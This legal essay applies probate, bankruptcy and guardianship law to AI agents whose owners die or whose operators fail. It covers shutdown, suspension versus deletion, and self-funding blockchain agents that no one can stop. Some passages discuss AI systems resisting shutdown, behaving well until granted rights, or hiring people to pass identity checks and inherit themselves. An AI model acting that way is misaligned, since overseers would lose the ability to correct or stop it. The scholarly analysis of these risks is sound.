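Nobody is obliged to open an estate. *Probate of Wills and Administration*, the Massachusetts version of the code with official comments, describes the court as wholly passive until someone with an interest in the estate, such as an heir or an unpaid creditor, asks it to act. An official can appoint a representative informally once seven days have passed since the death. If there is a dispute, the court can put a special representative in charge for up to 90 days. A representative's powers apply retroactively to anything useful he or she did before the appointment.

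The representative must take control of the dead person's property and take reasonable steps to protect it. Within three months of being appointed, the representative must prepare an inventory that gives each item's market value on the date of death. An AI agent could be hard to value. One that earned $2,000 a month might sell for a good deal, or for almost nothing if the buyer could set up a similar agent in an afternoon. Massachusetts penalises people who interfere with the property without authority. A son who guessed his mother's password and sent her agent's earnings to himself would have to repay the money and compensate the estate for any damage.

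Creditors then have a limited time to come forward. The periods differ between states, as the Utah Code's *Creditors' Claims* and a 2017 bill published by the Maine Legislature show:

| | Massachusetts | Utah | Maine (2017 bill) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to claim after a published notice | No such notice | 3 months | 4 months |
| Final deadline for claims from before the death | 1 year after death, by lawsuit | 1 year after death | 9 months after death |
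| Paid first if money is short | Costs of administration | Funeral | Costs of administration |

In Utah and Maine, a creditor who misses the deadline loses the claim against the heirs as well as the estate. Mortgages and other liens survive, and claims covered by liability insurance survive up to the policy's limit. The insurance exception is another reason to require insurance for AI agents.

Claims for harm that an agent does after its owner's death have a separate deadline. In Utah, the victim must claim within three months of the harm or a year of the death, whichever is later. If the owner died on 1 March 2027, the victim of a loss on 1 June would have until 1 March 2028, and the victim of a loss on 1 February 2028 would have until 1 May. The statute has no express exception for a victim who hasn't yet traced the agent. When an OpenAI agent broke into the Australian Medicare portal,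 the government heard about it twelve weeks later, which would have been almost all of a three-month period.

If the estate cannot pay everyone, the Utah Code puts funeral expenses first, then the costs of administration, debts and taxes with priority under federal law, medical bills from the last illness, and debts with priority under state law. The other creditors share what remains in proportion to their claims. Suppose an estate has $120,000, the higher-ranking items come to $70,000, and the remaining creditors are a bank owed $100,000 and a victim owed $400,000 for a loss the dead person's agent caused. The remaining $50,000 covers a tenth of their claims, so the victim receives $40,000 and the bank $10,000. Admiralty law would generally rank the victim ahead of an ordinary lender.

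Whatever is left after the debts are paid goes to the heirs, as the property itself where possible. An heir who receives something by mistake must return it along with any income from it, according to a marked-up text of the code from the Maine Legislature (2015). The representative can then close the estate by filing a sworn statement. The model code allows this no earlier than six months after the appointment.

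### When the representative has to pay

Executors were once commonly held personally liable for wrongs by employees who managed the property, unless a statute provided otherwise. The victim could normally reach the estate only after pursuing the executor. According to the comments in *Probate of Wills and Administration*, the code's drafters wanted to make the estate a "quasi-corporation" for such liabilities. A victim can now collect from the estate by suing the executor in an official capacity, and the executor's own savings are at risk only if the executor was personally at fault.

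An executor is therefore fairly safe if they have never heard of the dead person's AI agent, but probably not if they leave it running after receiving three complaints that it is sending customers' records to strangers. The representative can also become liable by paying debts too early or in the wrong order, or by signing a contract without disclosing that it is for the estate. Heirs can sue the representative for mismanagement, as the beneficiaries of a trust can sue a trustee.

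### A business with a four-month limit

The code's rule on businesses could matter a great deal for AI agents. If the dead person was running an unincorporated business, the representative may continue it for up to four months after being appointed, if this is a reasonable way to preserve its value. Continuing it for longer requires a court order, unless the representative turns the business into a company and no adult due to inherit it objects.

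An agent that translates manuals for paying customers looks like a business. If a court treated it as one, the representative would have four months to sell the agent, incorporate the business, or ask for more time. But the representative also has a general power, with no fixed limit, to keep the dead person's assets until distribution. The representative could try to rely on that power by arguing that the agent is just software the estate owns, like a spreadsheet. The argument is weak for an agent that makes new contracts every day and stronger for one that only sorts the family's photographs.

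The dead person's existing contracts remain in force. The representative can perform them, negotiate an end to them or refuse to perform, but the other side keeps its right to compensation. A customer who had paid for a year of translations would have a claim against the estate for the undelivered months, with the same priority as the bank in the example above.

### An agent whose principal has died

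A human agent's authority to act for a principal normally ends when the principal dies. Under the older rule, it ended at once, even if the agent had no way of knowing. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of American law, the authority lasts until the agent has notice of the death. Even a "durable" power of attorney, which continues after the principal loses mental capacity, ends at death.

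An AI agent is not an agent in this legal sense, and it won't stop when its user dies unless someone has designed it to. Suppose that a week after its owner's death, an AI agent orders $900 of computing time. The owner could no longer agree to anything, so it is doubtful that the order was valid when placed. The estate's representative can ratify acts that would have been proper for a representative, and would probably ratify this order if it kept up service to paying customers. If the representative doesn't ratify it, the seller might have to bear the loss.

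*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes that an agent's credentials lapse soon after it loses contact with its principal, which would better protect sellers. The interval is hard to choose, because a limit of two days would shut down the agents of people who are only on holiday, while a limit of six months would allow a lot of unsupervised trading.

### Getting into the accounts

An executor with legal authority over an agent may not know the password. The Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act* (2015), a model statute, is meant to let representatives, trustees and guardians manage digital property as much like physical property as possible. Most US states have adopted it. The Utah Code's *Fiduciary duty and authority* (2024) applies the usual duties of care, loyalty and confidentiality to this work.

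The act has an exception for private messages. According to Triage Cancer's *Estate Planning State Laws*, the representative may typically manage the dead person's online accounts but may read the messages only if that person had consented. This could make it hard to find out what an agent has been doing. If the agent negotiates by email, the evidence of its promises is in messages that the provider may refuse to hand over.

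The representative can ask a company to close the dead person's account by sending a death certificate and proof of the appointment. Under the Colorado Revised Statutes' *Fiduciary duty and authority*, the proof can include evidence linking the account to the user, or a court's finding that the user had the account. If an agent runs on a commercial service, closing the account in effect shuts it down. The statute also forbids the representative from impersonating the dead user, so the representative should not leave an agent writing to customers in the dead person's name.

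### Whether to switch it off

The code has no rule about switching off software, but most cases can be decided from the executor's general duties. An executor may pause an agent to control and protect property, and must stop a dangerous one or risk personal liability. Deletion needs more caution. If the will leaves the agent to a niece, deleting it destroys her inheritance, and if it was earning $2,000 a month, the other heirs and the creditors could also complain. In doubtful cases, an executor would be wise to pause the agent, keep a copy of its files and ask the court.

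The code lets a representative abandon property that is worthless or more trouble than it is worth, but this power is badly suited to AI agents. Unlike a broken sofa, an agent with access to a server and a bank account would keep operating after the representative abandoned it. A legislature that used the estate as a template should require the representative to shut an agent down before abandoning it.

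Someone might also want an AI system to represent them after death. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a work of speculative design, describes an "agentic will" that creates an autonomous executor once witnesses have verified the death. Under the Uniform Probate Code, an executor's powers come from a public appointment as well as the will, partly so that creditors have someone to claim against. An agent that began carrying out its maker's wishes on the day of the death could spend money owed to creditors. Someone who wants an AI system to keep running for years would do better to leave money to a human trustee.

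### The agent that pays its own bills

Leibo and colleagues give the example of an agent that pays for its own servers and does harm years after its owner's death. They expect a search for a responsible person to fail. Probate law makes that failure less certain than their example suggests. The agent cannot own anything, so the money in its account belonged to the owner and now belongs to the owner's successors, as does anything the agent has earned since the death. Within the time limits, a victim can have a representative appointed for the estate and claim against that money.

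Control is the harder problem. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) discusses agents that run on blockchains, which are shared databases that thousands of independent computers maintain and no single operator can shut down. Such an agent can hold its own digital wallet. Special hardware can generate and seal the wallet's keys so that even the person who deployed the agent cannot extract them. The agent freezes when its wallet is empty, but anyone can revive it by sending it money, even decades later.

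Agents of this kind already exist. Spore.fun, which started in 2024, runs agents that hold wallets, issue digital tokens to pay their costs and create successor agents. Some have died out under market pressure, so an agent that can pay its costs will not necessarily last. But if an executor inherited a successful agent with sealed keys, the executor would have a court document and no way to enforce it. The executor could still ask the exchanges and token issuers that the agent uses to refuse its business, much as gatekeepers would enforce a registered title.

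Hu and Fangting respond with a fictional technical standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent on the blockchain to have a human owner and a named heir. When a registry confirms the owner's death, the heir has a set period to claim the agent. If the heir doesn't claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner, and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a common pool. Hu and Fangting then look for ways to defeat their own rules. A thief could bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead. Someone who stood to gain a valuable agent would have a reason to kill its owner. An agent could hire people to pass identity checks on its behalf, invent a human heir and so inherit itself.

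Killing for an inheritance is an old problem, and most legal systems deal with it by disqualifying the killer. That remedy needs a court, which can also hear evidence about whether the owner is dead and whether the heir exists. The fictional standard goes wrong mainly because it is designed to work without a court. Hu and Fangting add safeguards to the standard and find that each one brings back another institution that the blockchain was meant to replace. They also concede that an agent's developer could ignore the standard.

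Another open question is whether an heir can refuse to inherit an AI agent. Existing law normally lets people refuse an inheritance, which then passes to whoever is next in line and eventually to the state if no one accepts it. An heir who suspects that an agent has done serious harm has good reason to refuse it.

### When nobody opens an estate

The main gap in the template is that a court acts only when someone applies. A man who lived alone and left $3,000 and an AI agent may have no heir willing to administer the estate. A creditor could apply, but only if the creditor knew of the death and expected to recover more than the proceedings would cost. Some places have a public administrator for such cases, but the administrator would first have to learn that the agent existed.

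Under the Massachusetts rules in *Probate of Wills and Administration*, someone who opens an estate more than three years after the death can do little more than confirm who inherited the property, and creditors can no longer present their claims. If the agent in Leibo and colleagues' example caused damage five years after the death, and nobody had opened an estate, the victim would probably have to sue the heirs as the agent's present owners. The heirs could answer that they had never heard of the agent, and a court would be unlikely to find them careless.

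A legislature could narrow this gap by letting the company that hosts an agent, or the registrar of AI agents if there is one, ask for a special representative with power to pause the agent. It could also exempt harm done by a running agent from the three-year limit. The limit exists so that heirs can eventually rely on what they have received, but that reason is less persuasive while the property is still injuring people.

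The Uniform Probate Code also has an option called universal succession, which is closer to Roman law. The heirs take over the assets and debts directly, without any administration. The text from the Maine Legislature limits each heir's share of a debt to that heir's share of the inheritance, so a daughter who inherited a quarter could owe up to $100,000 of a $400,000 claim. Universal succession would give an agent's victims someone to pursue immediately. But Massachusetts and Maine declined to adopt it, and an heir who understood the risk might refuse it anyway.

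An insolvent estate is simpler if somebody administers it. In Massachusetts, the representative reports the shortage to the court and divides the money among the creditors who prove their claims. Server bills during this period would presumably count as administration costs and be paid first, so every month the agent runs at a loss leaves less for its victims. The representative therefore has a strong reason to stop the agent quickly.

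### When the operator is a company that fails

American bankruptcy law treats a bankrupt company in a similar way to a dead person's estate. When a company files for bankruptcy, its property becomes a bankruptcy estate. In a liquidation, a bankruptcy trustee collects the property, sells it and pays the creditors in a fixed order. The court can let the trustee keep the business going for a limited time if that would help the creditors. The filing halts most lawsuits against the company but does not stop regulators from enforcing safety laws, so a regulator with power over AI agents could still order them shut down.

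In two bankruptcy cases, the US Supreme Court has decided questions that probate law leaves less clear. In *Reading Co. v. Brown* (1968), a court-appointed receiver was managing an insolvent company's building when his negligence caused a fire that spread to the neighbours' property. The Court ranked the neighbours' losses as a cost of administration, ahead of the company's older debts. Someone harmed by an AI agent that a bankruptcy trustee carelessly kept running could rely on the same reasoning. In *Midlantic National Bank v. New Jersey Department of Environmental Protection* (1986), the Court held that a trustee could not abandon property contaminated with toxic waste if doing so violated laws that protect public health. Those laws have no obvious equivalent for software yet, but a statute that prohibited leaving an agent running without supervision might have the same effect.

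The closure of Embodied shows how a company's failure can affect the people who use its AI product. Embodied, a California company, sold Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children that held conversations using language models on remote servers. In December 2024 Embodied announced it was closing because an investor had pulled out, and warned parents that the robots would soon stop working. Some parents filmed their children crying at the news. Embodied later released software that let owners run the robots from a home computer.

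That was a generous solution, but a bankruptcy trustee might not have been free to choose it. A trustee's job is to raise money for creditors, and giving away the software could reduce what a buyer would pay for it. The children's attachment would matter only if it made the product easier to sell. A buyer might also want the records of the children's conversations, although American law restricts sales of personal information that would break the company's own privacy policy.

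### Who has a say

An estate is better suited to winding things up than a trust set up to maintain an AI system. One identifiable person takes charge, creditors have a deadline for claims, and an heir or buyer eventually takes over whatever is worth keeping. When an AI agent's owner dies, this process handles control and shutdown reasonably well, and it covers liability up to the value of the estate's assets.

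The representative works for the heirs and the creditors. Customers have a say only if the estate owes them something. Clinics that relied on a dead programmer's booking agent, for example, could not insist that it keep running beyond the period they had paid for. A relative's attachment to an AI companion gives them no power beyond their share of the inheritance. If a brother inherits the companion and wants to delete it, his sister can try to buy it from him, and the code allows adult heirs to rearrange their shares by written agreement. A legislature could also let people who rely on an agent ask the court to postpone a shutdown.

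Hu and Fangting also ask whether the agent should have any say in who inherits it. Under present law it has none, because it is part of the property. A probate court can appoint someone to represent a baby who is an heir, but only because the baby is a person with a share in the estate.

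## Guardianship of those who cannot decide for themselves

A guardian has to make decisions for the benefit of a living person (the ward), such as a woman with advanced dementia, whereas an executor looks after property for a dead person's heirs and creditors. A ward has interests of her own, unlike a ship or an estate, so guardianship is the obvious template for anyone who thinks that AI systems might have interests too.

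### When a court appoints a guardian

In the United States, guardianship is a matter of state law. The Uniform Law Commission (2017) first published a model guardianship act in 1969 and revised it in 1982, 1997 and 2017, by which time nineteen states had adopted some version. The Hawaii House of Representatives' *Relating to the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act* (2023), a bill to adopt the latest version, defines the main roles. A guardian makes decisions about someone's personal affairs, such as where to live and which medical treatment to accept. A conservator manages the person's money and property. The 2017 act drops the word "ward" as outdated, though many lawyers still use it.

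Before appointing a guardian for an adult, a court must find that the adult cannot meet essential needs for health, safety or self-care. Maine has adopted the act, and the Maine Legislature's *§5-301. Basis for appointment of guardian for adult* requires clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" standard used in ordinary civil lawsuits. The adult must be unable to take in information or to make or communicate decisions, even with help. A man who can manage his affairs when his niece explains his letters to him does not meet this test.

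The court must also find that nothing less restrictive would work. The alternatives include a power of attorney, someone to receive benefit payments on the adult's behalf, and "supported decision-making", in which people the adult has chosen explain the options and the adult decides. If a guardian is necessary, the court may grant only the powers the adult's limitations require, under FindLaw's *§ 5-301. Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*. For example, it might let the guardian choose a nursing home but leave decisions about surgery to the adult.

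The adult can demand a jury trial on whether there are grounds for an appointment. Notice of the hearing must be in plain language and in at least 16-point type, and the adult cannot waive the notice.

### The guardian's duties and how they end

A guardian's first duty is to make the decision the ward would have made. Lawyers call this rule substituted judgment, and the Washington State Legislature has enacted it. The guardian infers this decision from the ward's past and present instructions, preferences, values and actions, and follows it unless that would unreasonably harm the ward. For example, if a devout vegetarian can no longer speak, her guardian should not let the nursing home serve her beef. The guardian decides according to the ward's best interest only when there is too little evidence of what the ward would have wanted.

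The guardian draws up a plan for the ward's care and reports to the court at least once a year. The court can remove a guardian who neglects the job. A guardian who wants to resign must ask the court and stays in office until it agrees. Leaving office does not cancel liability for earlier acts. The court can name a successor in advance to take over if the guardian dies.

Guardianship is supposed to last only as long as the need for it. In Mississippi, according to Better Chancery's *GAP Act* (2019), the guardian must tell the court immediately if the ward becomes capable of exercising rights that the court had taken away. The ward can also apply to end the guardianship, but ending it can take years. The Maine Monitor's *The decision that can last a lifetime* describes Cindy Thielen, whose mother became her guardian in 2011. Thielen went to university and asked the court to end the guardianship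 in 2015, but it did not end until 2022.

### The guardian ad litem

A guardian ad litem has a much narrower job, usually limited to one court case. The court appoints one when a person's interests would otherwise go unrepresented, for example when a child's parents are on opposite sides of a lawsuit over the child's money. The guardian ad litem tells the court what would be best for the person, but doesn't decide where the person lives or manage their bank account.

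The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *New uniform law expands protections in adult guardianship proceedings* (2017) notes that a lawyer appointed under the 2017 act must advocate for the client's wishes. If a man with dementia wants to go home but would probably fall down the stairs there, his lawyer must argue for going home, while the guardian ad litem may argue against it. The act therefore forbids one person from serving as both.

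### Who pays for the harm a ward does

American courts generally hold adults with mental disabilities liable for the harm they cause. In *McGuire v. Almy* (1937), the highest court of Massachusetts let a nurse recover damages from a patient who had hit her with a furniture leg. The court mentioned an argument that such liability makes the people in charge of a patient more watchful, because they may hope to preserve the patient's property.

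Guardians do not have to pay for harm caused by the person in their care merely because they are guardians. Suppose a woman with dementia leaves a pan on the stove, and the fire does $400,000 of damage next door. If she has $90,000, her neighbours can collect that and will bear the other $310,000 themselves or claim it from their insurers. But if her guardian was responsible for her safety, knew of two earlier fires and left the stove connected, the neighbours could sue the guardian for negligence.

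These rules would work badly for an AI system, which would have nothing to pay its victims with and whose guardian would be liable only if careless. A court can require a conservator to post a bond, but that bond protects the ward's property from the conservator and does not compensate the ward's victims. Leibo and colleagues suggest borrowing the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for an enslaved person to do business with. The owner was liable only up to the value of the fund. The modern equivalent would be registered capital or insurance for each AI agent, and a regulator, rather than the guardian, should set the amount.

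### Cruzan and the end of life support

The decision to end life support is the closest thing in guardianship law to deleting an AI system. The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Cruzan v. Director, Missouri Dept. of Health* (1990). Nancy Cruzan lost control of her car in January 1983 and went without oxygen for an estimated 12 to 14 minutes. She entered a persistent vegetative state, in which the body has reflexes but the patient shows no sign of awareness. Doctors thought she could live another thirty years with a feeding tube. Her parents, who were also her guardians, asked the hospital to remove the tube, and the staff refused without court approval.

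A trial judge approved the removal of Cruzan's feeding tube. About a year before the accident, she had told a housemate that she would not want to live unless she could do so "at least halfway normally". Missouri's highest court found this remark too unreliable and reversed, holding that her parents needed clear and convincing evidence of her wishes. The US Supreme Court ruled five to four that the Constitution allowed Missouri to insist on such evidence.

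The majority accepted that Cruzan's parents loved her, but held that Missouri could defer to the patient's wishes alone. Relatives may find it painful to watch someone go on living in such a condition, a feeling the Court called "not entirely disinterested". The Court allowed the high standard of proof because a wrongful removal of the feeding tube cannot be corrected, whereas new evidence or a medical advance may still correct a wrongful decision to keep it in place. New evidence did emerge later in 1990, when former co-workers came forward with memories of other conversations with Cruzan. A Missouri judge then approved the removal, and she died that December.

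The ruling let states decide when a guardian needs a judge's approval. In 1976, New Jersey's highest court left the decision in Karen Quinlan's case to her guardian and family. A California court later held that a conservator could have a feeding tube removed if the conservator acted in good faith, on medical advice and in the patient's best interest.

Substituted judgment is hardest to apply to people who have never been able to decide for themselves. In 1977 the highest court of Massachusetts applied it to Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with leukaemia and a profound intellectual disability, and allowed his doctors to withhold chemotherapy. Four years later New York's highest court considered John Storar, a 52-year-old with a similar disability and bladder cancer. The court thought it was unrealistic to ask what Storar would have wanted if he had been competent, and required his blood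 transfusions to continue.

In 1985 the New Jersey court set three tests for dealing with a patient's uncertain wishes. The case, *In re Conroy*, concerned an 84-year-old nursing home resident with a feeding tube.

| Evidence that the patient would refuse treatment | What else the court needs before treatment can stop |
| --- | --- |
| Clear | Nothing |
| Trustworthy but inconclusive | The burden of pain and suffering markedly outweighs the satisfactions of living |
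| None that is trustworthy | Suffering so severe that treatment would be inhumane |

If a patient met none of these tests, treatment had to continue.

### Owning an AI system or being its guardian

The owner of an AI system can delete it without any such inquiry. Leibo and colleagues write that ownership normally includes the power to transfer, modify or destroy the property at will, whereas a guardian has to manage the ward's affairs for the ward's benefit, much as directors have to manage a company for its benefit. A guardian who deleted a system to save on server bills would probably breach that duty.

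Leibo and colleagues object that both arrangements fail when nobody can find the responsible person. A system whose guardian disappears becomes an "orphan", and they conclude that the AI system itself needs a default legal status.

This objection is less persuasive for guardianship than for ownership. A court supervises a guardian and expects regular reports, so a missing report would warn it of a problem, and a successor named in advance could take over. Many states also have a public guardian for people with nobody else to act for them, and a legislature could create a similar office for AI systems. But the objection still holds for a system whose operator hid it from the beginning, because no court would be expecting reports about it.

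*How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) raises a more basic difficulty. Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which have rights and duties, and objects, which have neither. AI systems are objects wherever the law has addressed the question. On this analysis, a guardian for an AI system makes little sense while the law treats it as an object, because there are no rights for the guardian to exercise. Some legal systems do provide caretakers for rivers or religious idols, but those caretakers belong to a legal person that the law has created and human beings run. Alexander and colleagues expect hybrids of subject and object to fail, and their main example is American slavery.

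Alexander and colleagues also recognise that animal welfare laws protect animals without making them legal subjects. A statute could similarly appoint someone to inspect an AI system and report mistreatment while the system remained property. That official would resemble an animal welfare inspector or the enforcer of a purpose trust. Unlike a guardian, the official could not hold money for the system or sue in its name. Alexander and colleagues therefore seem right about full guardianship, but their argument does not rule out weaker forms of protection.

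The test for appointing a guardian also fits AI agents badly. The test is whether someone can take in information and communicate a decision. An agent that can compare the prices of three server companies and sign up with the cheapest can do both, even though it lacks legal capacity.

The rules for children are a closer match, since even a clever child needs an adult to act in law. According to Justia's *§5-401. Basis for appointment of conservator* (2023), a Maine court can appoint a conservator for a child's property on the ordinary civil standard of proof. But children become legal adults at eighteen, and a legislature would have to decide whether an AI system ever reaches a similar status.

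### Suspension and deletion

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, argue that US law would still allow someone to switch off an AI system that had rights, provided the shutdown was reversible. They do not think current systems qualify as persons, and they take no position on whether anyone should build systems that would. They offer a plan for what to do if someone builds one.

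They assume that an AI person would have a right to "continuity of existence", comparable to a human's right to life, that would include protection from permanent deletion. Switching the system off would not violate this right as long as someone kept both its weights and its current state, including its memory, because the same system could later resume. A pause would restrict only the system's liberty. Governments already restrict human liberty for public safety through quarantine, pre-trial detention and the commitment of dangerous psychiatric patients, subject to fair procedures.

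Courts that balance rights in this way usually ask for the least restrictive measure that will work. If a system has begun planning an attack on a power grid, a pause stops it as effectively as deletion would, so the government would find deletion very hard to justify. The reasoning in *Cruzan* about irreversible mistakes also supports a pause, since someone can restart the system if the alarm was false. In Cruzan's case, though, the cautious course was to continue treatment, which doctors could always stop later, while with a dangerous AI system it is to pause the system at once.

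In the pause Alexander and Simon describe, a specialised monitoring AI, which would not itself be a person, would temporarily disable any system that showed signs of danger. A board of humans and AI persons would then decide whether to restart it. The suspended system could not speak for itself, so an agent it had chosen in advance would represent it. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor recommended much the same precaution for patients in her separate opinion in *Cruzan*. She cited a 1988 survey in which 56 per cent of people had told relatives their wishes about life support, but only 15 per cent had completed a living will. She thought appointing a relative or friend to decide would help to fill the gap.

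The board would reconsider each suspension at regular intervals, and the government would have to justify continuing it. The government might also have to fund research into repairing the system. Without these duties, a suspension could last forever, and Alexander and Simon accept that this would amount to deletion. Thielen's seven-year wait suggests that this danger exists even when the ward is awake and can complain. A system that had already done serious harm would get a trial with a higher standard of proof. Deletion might be allowed as a sentence, under the same restrictions as the death penalty.

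An AI system clearly loses less by being suspended than by being deleted, but it can still lose opportunities. Alexander and Simon, who compare suspension to dreamless sleep, say that a suspended system loses no future opportunities. But by the time a tutoring system is restarted after five years, its pupils may have left school and no current software may run with it. Suspension is also feasible. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. An AI agent's memory and instructions would need preserving too, since a system restored from its weights alone might remember nothing.

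Storing a dangerous system is also riskier than deleting it, because a thief could copy the files and run them. Alexander and Simon concede that some risk would remain under their scheme. If nobody could store a particular system securely, the government would have a much better case for deleting it.

### The worry about the off-switch

Several prominent people in AI think recognising AI rights would be a mistake because it would get in the way of shutting systems down. Future of Citizenship's *Thanks to Rights-Balancing, We Don't Need to Choose* quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warning that "giving them rights would mean we're not allowed to shut them down". Alexander and Simon name Mustafa Suleyman, Max Tegmark and Yuval Noah Harari as sharing the concern.

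Bengio's warning overstates the legal obstacle, since governments lock up people every day who have a full set of rights. The practical problem of delay is more serious. Missouri's highest court ruled on Cruzan's case in 1988 and the US Supreme Court in June 1990, and the feeding tube stayed in place throughout. If an operator had to win a case like that before pausing an AI system, the system could do enormous damage in the meantime. Alexander and Simon avoid this by putting the pause before the hearing, but a legislature might not copy that part of their plan. Even if it did, operators might hesitate to pause a system if they expected to be sued for it.

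Their plan also depends on correctly identifying which systems are persons. The criteria they suggest include a reliable inclination to act morally, so a system that nobody could align with human values would probably not qualify, and there would be no legal barrier to switching it off. But a dangerous system might pass the test by behaving well until it had rights, and it would then have a representative and a right of appeal.

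In *Debatable AI Persons*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel considers AI systems whose personhood is uncertain. Giving them full rights might require people to accept extraordinary risks for beings that may not be persons. One alternative he describes is to protect these systems like dogs or laboratory animals, so that nobody could abuse them for fun or delete them without a good reason. Such a rule would address much of the practical worry, because the operator could still pause a system at any time and only deletion would be harder.

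Alexander and Simon also argue that rights could make shutdown easier. A capable system might resist being switched off if it expected deletion, but cooperate if the law guaranteed that it would be switched back on. They rely on the "off-switch game", a mathematical model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues in which a machine's willingness to be switched off depends on how much it expects to lose. The logic is sound, but it applies only if the system cares about its own survival and believes the guarantee. A government that had kept earlier systems suspended for decades would find it hard to convince a new system that the guarantee was real.

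### Evidence of what is good for the system

A guardian has to know something about the ward, and nobody has a list of basic needs for an AI system like the one that applies to any person. Even a stranger appointed as a man's guardian knows that he needs food and warmth and should not be in pain. A daughter who becomes her father's guardian may also have forty years of conversations to draw on.

The system may be able to say what it wants, but its developer has shaped the answer. A company could train a model to say that it is content to be deleted, or train another to plead for its life because users find that endearing. A guardian could learn little from either statement. The fallback tests in *Conroy* would not help either, because both depend on the patient's suffering, and Alexander and Simon acknowledge that there are no generally accepted indicators of feelings or consciousness in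 AI systems. A strict application of *Conroy* would therefore forbid the deletion of nearly every AI system that had a guardian, because nobody could prove whether it suffers.

Alexander and Simon suggest retraining as a treatment for dangerous systems, comparable to court-ordered medication for a psychiatric patient. A guardian using substituted judgment would ask whether the system would have agreed to it. But retraining might change the preferences the guardian is consulting, so that the system objects beforehand and approves afterwards. Alexander and Simon report that Schwitzgebel calls this kind of intervention "brainwashing". They think some forms of retraining may be closer to education, and that courts should prefer those where possible.

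A legislature could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the guardian a few specific tasks, such as making sure that someone preserves the system's files and that nobody deletes them without a hearing. The guardian could do these without knowing whether the system feels anything, while broader discretion would require more guessing.

### The operator as guardian

An operator's financial interests could conflict with its duties as guardian, though a court might appoint it because it knows the system best and already controls it. Suppose a company runs a companion system that earns $30,000 a month. If there were good evidence that constant use was distressing the system, a loyal guardian would reduce its hours, but doing so would lose the company money. If earnings later fell below the cost of the servers, the company would have a reason to conclude that deletion was in the system's best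 interest.

To prevent similar conflicts of interest among humans, the 2017 act generally bars the owner or staff of a care home from becoming a resident's guardian unless they are relatives. The operator of an AI system is in much the same position as the care home, since it houses the ward and profits from doing so. In *Cruzan*, the Supreme Court was cautious about deferring even to loving parents with no financial motive.

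An independent guardian would be better, but someone has to pay for one. Courts usually pay a human guardian out of the ward's property, and an AI system has none. If each operator paid a guardian of its own choosing, guardians who caused trouble for operators would get little work. A levy on all operators, with a court or public office appointing the guardians, would weaken the incentive to please operators.

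The court could also appoint a guardian ad litem whenever an operator applied to delete a system, but the guardian might not oppose the deletion. In *Cruzan*, the guardian ad litem believed that removing Nancy Cruzan's feeding tube was in her best interest, but he appealed against the decision allowing it because he felt a duty to take such a new question to the state's highest court. The US Supreme Court cited his predicament to show that such hearings may not be truly adversarial. A court considering deletion might need a second lawyer whose only task was to argue for keeping the system.

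Even an independent guardian should not control the emergency switch. The guardian owes loyalty to the ward, but people harmed by a dangerous system need someone who can act for them. The operator and a regulator should each be able to pause the system without asking the guardian. The guardian's consent would be needed only for irreversible changes.

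## Rivers and Hindu deities with human representatives

Guardianship would work for an AI system only if a legislature first made the system a legal person and decided who should represent it. New Zealand has done this for a river, and Indian courts have done so for Hindu deities. Neither a river nor a deity can tell a court what it wants, so judges need another way to distinguish a good representative from a bad one.

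### Stone's case for guardians

The American law professor Christopher Stone made the best-known argument for such guardians in a 1972 article, *Should Trees Have Standing?* If a factory polluted a stream, the stream had no legal claim. A farmer downstream might sue, but might also accept a payment and let the pollution continue. A farmer who won would recover only the farm's losses, not the cost of restoring the stream. Stone proposed that the stream have rights of its own, and that someone worried about it could ask a court to appoint a guardian. The guardian would inspect the stream, sue in its name and manage any damages as a fund for its benefit.

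Stone expected critics to say that nobody knows what a stream wants. He answered that a lawn shows it needs water by drying out. He thought a guardian could be surer that a stand of pine trees wanted an end to smog than directors could be that their company wanted to pay a dividend. His argument is convincing for injuries that a scientist can measure, but less helpful if removing an old dam would benefit one species of fish and harm another. The guardian's choice will then reflect somebody's idea of what the river is for.

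Stone also accepted that rivers drown people and ruin crops, and suggested that a river's fund could pay the victims. Justice William O. Douglas endorsed Stone's proposal the same year in his dissent in *Sierra Club v. Morton*, a case about a planned ski resort in California. The majority held that an environmental group can sue only if it shows injury to itself or its members.

### The Whanganui River

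The Whanganui River runs from the mountains of New Zealand's North Island to the Tasman Sea. The Māori tribes (iwi) of the river regard it as an ancestor and contested the government's control of it for more than a century. According to the explanatory note to the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Bill*, their grievances included the removal of minerals and traditional structures from the river and the diversion of its headwaters for hydroelectric power. The two sides signed a settlement in 2014, and Parliament made it law in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017*.

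Under the Act, the river and its tributaries, with all their physical and metaphysical elements, form an indivisible living whole called Te Awa Tupua. It is a legal person, with all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of one. Leibo and colleagues point out that the law does not depend on any claim that the river is conscious.

An office called Te Pou Tupua exercises these rights, and two people hold it jointly. The tribes with interests in the river nominate one, the environment minister nominates the other for the government, and the two sides jointly appoint both for three years. The office-holders must act in the river's interests and follow four "intrinsic values" listed in the Act, one of which describes the tribes' inalienable connection with the river and their responsibility for its health. According to the Whanganui Chronicle, the office represents neither the government nor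 the tribes.

Neither side can dismiss an office-holder without the other's agreement. This protects an office-holder who annoys the government, but also a lazy one whom only one side wants to replace. The office publishes an annual report, and the Auditor-General audits its accounts. If the office consents to a project that needs an environmental permit, the authority deciding on the permit must still take account of any harm to the river. A similar rule for AI would limit the damage a guardian could do by siding with the operator.

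The Act also set up a fund for the river's health and well-being, and the government contributed NZ$30 million to it. Applicants compete for grants from that contribution. The office has more freedom over the fund's income and can use it to pay its own costs.

The Act changed less about ownership than the declaration of personhood might suggest:

| Property or right | Position under the Act |
| --- | --- |
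| Most government-owned parts of the riverbed | Te Awa Tupua owns them but cannot sell or mortgage them |
| Other parts of the riverbed | The existing owners keep them unless they agree to a transfer |
| Water and fish | Te Awa Tupua gains no ownership of either |
| Existing permits and structures | They continue as before |
| Public access and navigation | They continue as before |

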